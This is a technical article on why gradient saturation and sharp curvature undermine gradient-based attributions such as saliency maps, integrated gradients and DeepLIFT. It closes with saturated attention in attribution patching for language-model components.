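# Gradient saturation and sharp curvature as obstacles to faithful local explanation of deep networks

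## What a local explanation claims and how gradients supply one

A local explanation explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model, such as why it labeled a photograph "goldfish" or a patient's scan high risk. For deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple operations with learned weights, the explanation is usually an attribution, a set of scores representing how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. In an image, the features are pixels, and software displays their scores as a heatmap over the picture. In a text, they are words or pieces of words. A doctor might use an attribution to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation, and an engineer might use one to check whether a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them.

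Many attribution methods compute their scores from the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The gradient takes little compute, since standard software calculates it in one backward pass, and it requires no change to the model. How much it explains about a prediction depends on the shape of the network's function around the input, which in deep networks is often nearly flat or sharply curved.

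### Scores, probabilities and slopes

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and computes a raw score for every class. These raw scores are the logits, written $S_1, S_2, \dots$ below. A last step, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Anyone explaining a classifier's prediction has to choose between explaining the logit and explaining the probability. Logits of 4, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. If the two rival logits each fall by 1, the probability of the leading class rises to 97.6 percent, although its own logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early and influential work on gradient heatmaps, uses raw class scores instead of probabilities for roughly this reason. Practice still varies, so $F(x)$ here denotes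 whichever output is being explained.

The gradient of $F$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives, $\partial F/\partial x_1$ to $\partial F/\partial x_n$. Each of them is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves a little and all the others stay put. Together they give the first-order approximation, which holds for a small change $\delta$ to the input:

$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

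The right-hand side is a linear model whose weights are the entries of the gradient, so the gradient can serve as an explanation. Simonyan and colleagues start from linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear model approximates it close to any given image, so one can look at the weights of that approximation instead. The gradient therefore explains the approximation, not the network. The approximation is good near $x$, but we can't tell from the gradient alone how close to $x$ we have to stay.

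### Sensitivity and contribution

People use the same heatmap to answer two different questions. The first, about sensitivity, is which small changes to the current input would alter the output. The second, about contribution, is which features account for the difference between the network's output on this input and its output on a reference input, called the baseline. For image networks, the baseline is often a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that attribution needs a baseline, which represents the absence of a cause, because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

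The literature has several names for this distinction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the two kinds "local" and "global" attribution. These names can mislead, because both kinds concern a single prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on explaining language models, distinguishes sensitivity from saliency. It explains that a model may be sensitive to the word at some position, but whether that word mattered for the prediction depends on which word it is.

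The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues assigns each pixel the absolute value of the class score's partial derivative with respect to that pixel (for a colour image, the largest value across the three colour channels). The map measures sensitivity, so a large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a good deal. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classifies the map as a form of local sensitivity analysis, which studies infinitesimal changes around an input's current value, and notes that such maps tend to look noisy.

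Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative, sign included, by the value of the feature:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

According to Ancona and colleagues, multiplying the gradient by the input was first proposed as a way to get sharper pictures. They offer a better justification, which is that the product estimates how much the output would drop if the feature went from its current value to zero. This makes it an answer to the contribution question with zero as an implicit baseline. The estimate extends the slope at $x$ to zero, so it can be badly wrong on a curved function.

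Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes. Take a baseline $x'$, draw the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and average the partial derivative over all points on the line. Then multiply by the distance the feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

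Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, computing one gradient at each.

### A model where the answers agree

A linear model shows how the three methods relate. Ancona and colleagues use the example $F = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, which forecasts a person's capital in ten years from the amounts put into two investments. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the forecast is 115,000 dollars.

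| | First investment | Second investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| IG, baseline (100,000, 0) | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The gradient ranks the second investment far above the first, which is the right order for deciding where the next dollar should go. To explain where the 115,000 dollars came from, gradient times input is the right measure, and it ranks the first investment far higher. With a baseline of zero, IG gives the same figures as gradient times input, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere and averaging the gradient doesn't change it. So in the linear case, the three methods differ only by a factor of the input. The baseline still matters, as the last row shows. If the baseline portfolio already holds the first investment,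 the second accounts for the whole difference.

Ancona and colleagues also prove a rough converse. They require the attributions of any group of features to sum to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. The contribution methods they study meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot fully record how features interact. When the model does behave linearly, the methods all give the same attributions.

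The simplest example of an interaction is the product $F = x_1 x_2$, which equals 1 at the input (1, 1). The gradient and gradient times input are both (1, 1) there, so gradient times input assigns 2 units of credit for an output of 1. IG from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the gradient is also $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Since $\alpha$ averages one half between 0 and 1, each feature gets one half, and the total matches the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same product as the running example in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. When they move the baseline to (1, 0), the attribution becomes (0, 1), although the model and prediction are the same. They regard both answers as valid, each relative to its own baseline.

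That the total comes out right is no accident. IG always satisfies completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To prove this, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its derivative is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 shows that $g(1) - g(0)$ equals the sum of the attributions.

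Completeness requires an attribution's scores to sum to the change in output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this grounds the magnitude and sign of the scores. A score of 0.3 means that 0.3 of the change in output is attributed to that feature. Completeness fixes only the total, so a method could satisfy it by assigning the whole change to one arbitrary pixel. Gradient times input is not complete in general. Sarpong and Commey list it in one table as complete only for linear models, which is slightly too strict. It is also complete for networks of ReLU units (units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero) if they have no constant terms. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and completeness follows from this scaling.

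### How to judge an explanation

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually does. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person expects to see and is much easier to check. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition and missed on 46.4 percent of test images, while the winner, which had trained on human-drawn boxes, missed on 29.9 percent. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, and it shows that the maps tend to fall on the object, but it doesn't show that the network relied on the object. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that correctly marks the road scores worse when it is graded against a box around the car.

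An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not change. Stability is desirable because people will not put much trust in heatmaps that disagree about two indistinguishable pictures. But stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that the most stable explanation is the same heatmap for every input, which contains no information about the model.

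Researchers have turned both notions into numbers.

- Deletion and insertion curves, from Petsiuk and colleagues, track the probability of the predicted class while a program removes pixels from the image, or adds them to a blurred copy, in order of attribution; a good ranking makes the deletion curve fall fast (small area under it) and the insertion curve rise fast (large area).
- The area between perturbation curves compares two deletion runs, one that starts with the highest-ranked features and one that starts with the lowest-ranked; the wider the gap between the curves, the better the ranking separates what matters from what does not.
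- Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, compares the change in output that an explanation $\Phi$ predicts for a random perturbation $I$ of the input with the change that really occurs, and averages the squared error: $\mathbb{E}\big[(I^{\top}\Phi - (F(x) - F(x-I)))^2\big]$.
- Maximum sensitivity, from the same paper, is the largest change in the explanation that any perturbation within a radius $r$ of the input can cause; in practice one estimates it by sampling.

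"Sensitivity" has a different meaning in that last item, where it is how much the explanation changes when the input changes, so higher sensitivity means less stability. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word in yet another way, for an axiom that requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ.

Infidelity scores also depend on the question being asked, which is set by the choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove that for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity tends to the plain gradient. If the only perturbation is instead the full step from the input back to a baseline, the best explanations are those that satisfy completeness when multiplied by that step. A correctly computed gradient map may therefore score very well for sensitivity but poorly for contribution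 on the same image.

None of these numbers measures an explanation against the correct one, because nobody knows the correct one for a real network. Sarpong and Commey say that no ground-truth attribution exists. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the possible causes of a result. When a heatmap looks odd, the method may be at fault, or the network may really be using odd features. When deleting pixels makes the score collapse, the pixels may have mattered, or the altered image may simply be unlike anything in the training data.

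Agreement between attribution methods cannot replace a known correct explanation either, and the methods agree little. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The closest thing to a known correct explanation comes from artificial set-ups, in which an experimenter plants a telltale word in the training texts, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and then checks whether an attribution method ranks it near the top.

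### A plateau and a crumpled surface

Suppose a network has only two input features, so we can picture its output as the height of a landscape over a flat map. The gradient at an input points straight uphill from that spot, and its length is the steepness there.

Now suppose the model's output rises steeply along the path from the baseline but levels off well before the input. This flattening is called saturation. The gradient at the input is then close to zero in every direction. That accurately answers the sensitivity question, since small changes to the input barely change the output, but it is useless for explaining how the output became so high. Saturation does occur in image classifiers. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a case in which the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth of the line from a black image to the photograph.

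The other obstacle is sharp curvature, where a tiny change in the input can turn the gradient in a different direction while hardly changing the output. The function computed by a network of ReLU units consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, much like a crumpled sheet of paper that has been roughly smoothed out. The sheet may tilt gently overall, but its small facets tilt in many directions, so a small step across a crease can change which way is uphill. Two photographs that no viewer could tell apart, with the same label and nearly the same score, may therefore receive quite different gradient maps, even though each map correctly measures the slope at its own point.

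## Saturation: why the gradient vanishes where the output is flat

A function of a single input feature can saturate. Take $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, while the derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, falls from 5 to 0.034. Gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0.034, although $x$ accounts for the whole rise of 0.993. IG gives 0.993 because it averages the slope between the baseline and the input. The gradient is still the correct slope at $x = 1$. If $x$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the output falls by 0.0044, and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0034.

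### Squashing functions, inactive units and maxima

The textbook cause of flatness is a squashing function, which maps any number into a fixed range. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps to values between 0 and 1. Its derivative, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is 0.25 at $z = 0$, about 0.018 at $z = 4$ and about 0.0003 at $z = 8$. The backward pass multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so a saturated unit shrinks every gradient that passes through it. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) shows this in recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one element at a time) whose workings are fully known. When a key internal value was almost completely saturated, gradient times input produced a heatmap of zeros. The softmax in a language model's attention layers can also saturate.

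ReLU units do not squash large values, but they are exactly flat for negative ones. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-unit network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The unit is on at the baseline and holds the output down to 0. As $x$ grows it turns the unit off, and from $x = 1$ onwards the output stays at 1. Here the feature does its work by switching a unit off, and a unit that is off passes no gradient back. IG gives the correct total of 1, since the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, and the average of one half multiplies a distance of 2. (Walker and colleagues print 2 for this example, which would violate completeness.)

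The gradient at an inactive unit also doesn't show what a larger input would do. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input (0, 0), where the output and both partial derivatives are zero, although larger features would switch the unit on. The paper counts such flat regions as a failure of IG too, because IG gives zero if the whole line from the baseline lies in the flat region. This criticism seems too harsh, since the output is then zero at both ends of the line and there is no difference to attribute. To learn what would happen if the features grew, a user would have to look at inputs that neither the gradient at this point nor this path covers.

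A maximum is flat in every input except the largest. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in a small window. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is 1 for the larger value and 0 for the other, however close the two are. For a minimum, the whole gradient goes to the smaller value.

The table compares these functions with the redundant case discussed next. In every row, the baseline input and its output are both zero. The fourth column gives the drop in output from setting one feature to zero and leaving any others unchanged.

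| Function and input | Output | Gradient | Drop from removing one feature | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-e^{-5x}$ at 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 0.9) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

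IG's attributions always add up to the correct total, but how it divides that total among the features is debatable. For the minimum at (1, 3), it assigns everything to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches features on one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. It would give each feature one half, since the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

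### Redundant evidence

The last row of the table is the troublesome one because in $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, either feature alone can raise the output to its maximum of 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above that maximum, so both partial derivatives are zero. Setting either feature to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises until the halfway point and then stays flat, so IG gives each feature one half.

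Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this small network to show that removal experiments fail under saturation, as gradients do. Single-feature ablation (deleting one feature and rerunning the model) takes a large step, but when the evidence is redundant, the remaining feature keeps the output on the plateau. When the output needs both features, ablation overcounts their effects, so the drops for the minimum add up to 2 although the total to explain is only 1.

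Philosophers call this problem overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that it threatens every method that intervenes on one part of a network at a time, and that finding such causes may require searching over sets of parts. This search takes a lot of computation, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels and far more groups of three or more.

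Trained networks do contain redundancy on this scale. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) removed components from transformers trained on a sorting task. Removing the components of one group one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percent on average, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8 percent. These were internal components, not input features, and their gradient scores were high. Redundancy therefore does not always flatten the gradient, but removing redundant components one at a time still understates their importance.

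*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests attribution methods on redundant input features. It generates two patches for an image, either of which alone produces the full output, and checks whether a method credits both. Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to credit only one, as one would expect from its design. Most of the other methods credited both, but some of them also credited patches that had no effect on the output. Crediting both patches is therefore weak evidence that a method has divided credit fairly.

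### From logits to probabilities

Softmax is itself a squashing function. With two classes, the probability $p$ of the first is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla(S_1 - S_2)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. At $p = 0.999$ it is 0.000999, so the probability's gradient is about a thousand times smaller than the logit difference's gradient. The factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change the direction of the gradient or the ranking of the features. A heatmap scaled to its own brightest pixel would look the same without it. The shrinkage causes problems when comparing scores between inputs or summing gradients from several points, because points where the model is confident have very small gradients and contribute little to the sum.

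Saturation can also distort contribution scores. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the output $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, which is 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0). At (50, 0) the output is practically 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole increase of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still practically 1, but each feature gets only 0.25. The contribution of $x_1$ to the logit has doubled, yet its score has halved. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the logit rather than to the output.

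Explaining the logit removes the shrinkage, but a single logit doesn't determine the prediction. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. If a network added 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel to every logit, that pixel would dominate the gradient of each logit without affecting any prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to the class being explained. One can also explain the difference between two logits, which shows why the model chose one class over the other.

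With more than two classes, the probability's gradient has a different direction from the logit's:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching identity for Grad-CAM, a method that builds coarse heatmaps from gradients at a late layer of an image network. The identity weights each rival class $k$ by its probability, so the strongest rivals largely determine the map. The paper describes the choice between logits and probabilities as still debated. Someone who wants to know how the predicted class differs from its nearest competitor has good reason to use the probability's gradient, or at least its direction, and correct for its size.

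### How flat trained networks are

Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes only the flatness that softmax adds. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, were among the first to measure the flatness that remains. They scaled 30 random ImageNet photographs from black to normal brightness and recorded the top class's score in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. The probability flattened for every image, even when its final value was well below 1, and for most images it did so at about a fifth of normal brightness. The logits and the layers inside the network flattened too. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the direction of the activation vector hardly changed once brightness passed 60 percent of normal.

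A good image classifier should behave this way, because a dim photograph of a camera still shows a camera. How long the output stays flat varies with the model and the kind of data. In a language model, the predicted probability of the next word had nearly always levelled off by the time the word vectors reached full size. In a network that predicts whether a molecule binds to a target, the output was flat for only the last tenth of the way to the full input.

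The result conflicted with the common expectation that a well-trained network would have few saturated units, since such units were known to hinder training. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesized in the 2016 paper that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features, when the input is far from the decision boundary. This fits the usual training objective, whose gradient with respect to a logit shrinks as the probability of the correct class nears 1.

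Their best-known example is a photograph that Inception labels "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so they concluded that the gradient had failed to pick out the pixels that mattered. Softmax alone can't explain the misplaced highlights, because it shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor, about 160 at that probability, which doesn't change where the highlights fall.

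In a second example, the language model is given "the shareholders claimed more" and predicts "than" with a probability of 0.53. IG gives "more" a score of 0.66, by far the largest of the four words, while the gradient gives it −0.0009. English speakers would find IG's score more plausible, but this judgement was not checked by removing the word.

Shrikumar and colleagues, however, found a case where saturation seemed to matter little. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and tried to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels chosen using attributions. Integrated gradients (IG) did about as well as gradient times input, so they inferred that saturation is not common on MNIST. On simple tasks, IG may therefore offer little improvement for its extra computation.

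The brightness curves all follow the output along only one line. Where a curve is flat, the slope along that line is near zero, but the gradient may still be large in other directions, just as a level footpath may cross a steep hillside. A flat curve is therefore not enough to show that the gradient has vanished at the input. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) plots a logit for a photograph of a harvester that barely changes after the first third of the line from a grey image, yet the gradient stays well above zero over the remaining two thirds. This matters a great deal for methods that add up gradients along such a line.

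### DeepLIFT: differences instead of derivatives

Shrikumar and colleagues' own remedy, DeepLIFT, keeps the backward pass but replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences. It works as follows.

1. Choose a reference input (a baseline, in the terms used above), run the network on it and store the value of every unit.
2. Run the network on the actual input and subtract, which gives each unit a difference from its reference value, written $\Delta$.
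3. Assign a multiplier to each step of the computation. For a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight. For a unit that turns one number $z$ into another number $y$, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the "Rescale" rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta z$.
4. Multiply the multipliers along every route from a feature to the output, and add up the routes, just as ordinary backpropagation does with derivatives.
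5. Multiply the result by the feature's own difference $\Delta x_i$ to get its contribution.

The redundant network shows how the Rescale rule avoids the zero gradient on the plateau. Its output $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ equals $1 - h$, where $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$. At the reference (0, 0), $z$ and $h$ are both 1, and at the input (1, 1), $z$ is −1 and $h$ is 0. The ReLU's derivative at −1 is zero, which would block the backward pass, but the Rescale multiplier is $\Delta h/\Delta z = (-1)/(-2) = 0.5$. The multipliers from $x_1$ to the output are −1, 0.5 and −1. Their product is 0.5 and each feature changes by 1, so each gets a contribution of 0.5, as with IG. The contributions always add up to the change in output, and the method needs one backward pass where IG needs dozens or hundreds.

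Finite differences also remove a jump in attribution that derivatives cause. For a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ and a reference of 0, gradient times input is zero just below $x = 10$ but 10.01 at $x = 10.01$, where the output and the DeepLIFT attribution are both 0.01.

The Rescale rule still gives all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative influences on a unit separately. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ can be written as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At (1, 3), the ReLU receives +3 from $x_2$ and −1 from $x_1$. Adding the +3 first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it after the −1 raises the output by 2, so the positive part gets the average, 2.5. The same averaging gives the negative part −0.5. The first term of the formula gives $x_2$ a credit of 3, and subtracting the ReLU's contributions leaves $x_2$ with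 $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $x_1$ with $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$.

To test whether this matters in practice, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences in which they had planted binding sites for two proteins. For the label that required both sites, gradient times input, IG and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally gave no positive credit to a strong site for one of the proteins, TAL1. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. In the earlier, convolutional layers, RevealCancel added noise because it could pass credit to units that had not responded to anything, so Shrikumar and colleagues preferred a mixture of the two rules. They left open how to handle max operations other than by using the plain gradient.

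DeepLIFT's cost is that its scores depend on how a network is written. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function of two features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). In $f$, the outer unit's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is one half and the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer unit's input goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the contributions are 2 and −1. IG uses only gradients of the overall function, so it gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

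Sundararajan and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the chain rule, which does not hold in general for finite differences. The ratios do cancel in a single chain of one-input units, so the problem starts where a unit has several inputs and the attribution rule has to divide a joint change among them. How serious this is depends on what one wants to explain. An explanation of input–output behavior should not depend on which of the two networks training happened to produce, but someone studying the internal computation might accept different explanations for different computations. IG's invariance also does not extend to networks that are only nearly equivalent. *White-Box LSTMs* reports different IG heatmaps for three versions of a network that compute nearly identical functions with different degrees of saturation.

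DeepLIFT and IG are closer than this dispute suggests. According to Sarpong and Commey, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule converges to IG as the increments between reference and input become small. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, a widely known method based on DeepLIFT that averages DeepLIFT scores over many references to approximate Shapley values.

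### Whether a zero gradient is an error

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that gradients violate their sensitivity axiom, because the only feature in $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ gets a score of zero at $x = 2$. A defender can reply that zero is the correct slope there. The axiom compares an input with a baseline, but the plain gradient uses no baseline, so the criticism applies only if the gradient was meant to measure contribution.

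The reply is convincing for the reflex camera example. Blacking out a region is a large change, whereas the gradient describes the effect of tiny ones. The score may well have been most sensitive to slight changes in the pixels above the camera, which the experiment didn't test. But the experiment does show that the map was a poor guide to which pixels were necessary for the prediction, and most people would have read it as such a guide.

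The same applies when evidence is redundant. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk because of two blood markers, either of which would have been enough. The gradient for each marker is zero, which correctly indicates that a small measurement error in one marker would not change the rating. But a doctor who wants to know why the rating is high would be wrong to conclude from these zeros that neither marker played a part.

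Even as a measure of sensitivity, a zero gradient describes the output only near the input. In the same one-unit network, the gradient is zero at both $x = 2$ and $x = 1.001$, but lowering $x$ by 0.01 changes nothing in the first case and lowers the output by 0.009 in the second. The gradient contains no information about how far the plateau extends, so we can conclude only that changes below some unknown size have no effect.

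*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that a baseline makes the attribution depend on an arbitrary choice, and proposes crediting the network's constant terms as well as its inputs. For the one-unit network at $x = 2$, the input still gets 0 and the outer constant gets 1. This is arithmetically correct, because the output on the plateau equals that constant. But it is of little use to someone who wants to know what the input did, since the constant is the same for every input, and $x$ had to rise from 0 to 1 before the output could reach it.

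Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. For saturation, the answer can be more definite, because the user's question often determines which attribution is appropriate. However, a plateau is hard to notice in a heatmap, because each heatmap is normally scaled to its own largest value, which makes the tiny slopes on a plateau look as bright as the steep slopes leading up to it.

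## Saturated attention in language models

Saturation also distorts attributions to a model's internal components. Language model researchers often want to know which components produce a behavior, such as completing "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their main components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, whose neurons process each position separately. The studies below compare gradient estimates of a component's importance with its experimentally measured effect to determine how wrong the estimates are.

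### Patching by experiment and by gradient

Activation patching measures a component's effect using two prompts, for example one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. The experimenter runs the model on the Beijing prompt and stores the activation (the internal value) of every component. The experimenter then runs the Barcelona prompt, replaces one component's activation with its stored value, and lets the later layers recompute. The component's effect is the resulting change in a score, such as the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China".

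Every component needs its own run, which is too slow for large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a$ is a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt, and $M$ the score, the estimate is

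$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)^{\top}\, \nabla_a M(a)$$

This is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, so it fails wherever the gradient at $a$ poorly predicts the effect of changing $a$ all the way to $a'$.

### A key that holds all the attention

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can read, giving each of those positions a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors.

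Suppose there are two keys, with scores of 10 and 0. The first gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or 0.99995. Replacing it with a key from another prompt that scores 0 makes both weights 0.5, so this patch cuts the first weight by about 0.5. The slope of a weight $s$ with respect to its own score is $s(1-s)$, the same factor that shrinks the gradients of output probabilities. Here the slope is 0.000045, and multiplying it by the change of 10 gives an estimated cut of only 0.0005, about 1,100 times too small. If the two positions hold different information, half of the head's output has changed, yet the key ranks near the bottom by this estimate.

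Overestimating an effect is less harmful than underestimating it. If both scores start at 0 and the patch raises one to 10, the slope of 0.25 predicts that the attention weight will rise by 2.5, but it rises by 0.5. Practitioners usually check the top-ranked components with real patches, so they would discover this mistake, but they would not check an underestimated component near the bottom of the ranking.

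### The repairs of 2024

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, handles saturated attention by recomputing the softmax. For each query or key, it computes the attention weights that the patch would actually produce, then multiplies the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. The change of 0.5 in the example is then exact, and the method uses a straight-line approximation only for the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

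AtP\* also addresses errors caused by cancellation, which are unrelated to flatness. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 percent, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Near-cancellation rarely persists across all these passes. Of the three neurons whose rankings GradDrop corrected most in one test, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects.

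Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts included the city and country pair, a random pair of text excerpts, and indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name. They counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every gradient-free shortcut they tried, and AtP\* usually did better still. On the city prompt in the 12-billion-parameter model, many of the missed components were keys and queries whose patches greatly changed the attention weights, and recomputing the softmax brought most of the improvement. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because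 cancellations tend to be specific to one prompt. They evaluated rankings, so their results do not show how far the estimated effects were from the true ones.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) averaged gradients instead. To find circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a task, they scored the connections between components. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 such connections. The gradient version of this search is called edge attribution patching (EAP). Their variant, EAP-IG, computes the gradient at several blends of the two prompts' word vectors and averages the results, as integrated gradients does. It needs few points, and they used five. Averaging the slope in the two-key example at scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 shows why a few points help. The predicted cut is then 0.25, half the true value, whereas the single slope gave 0.0005.

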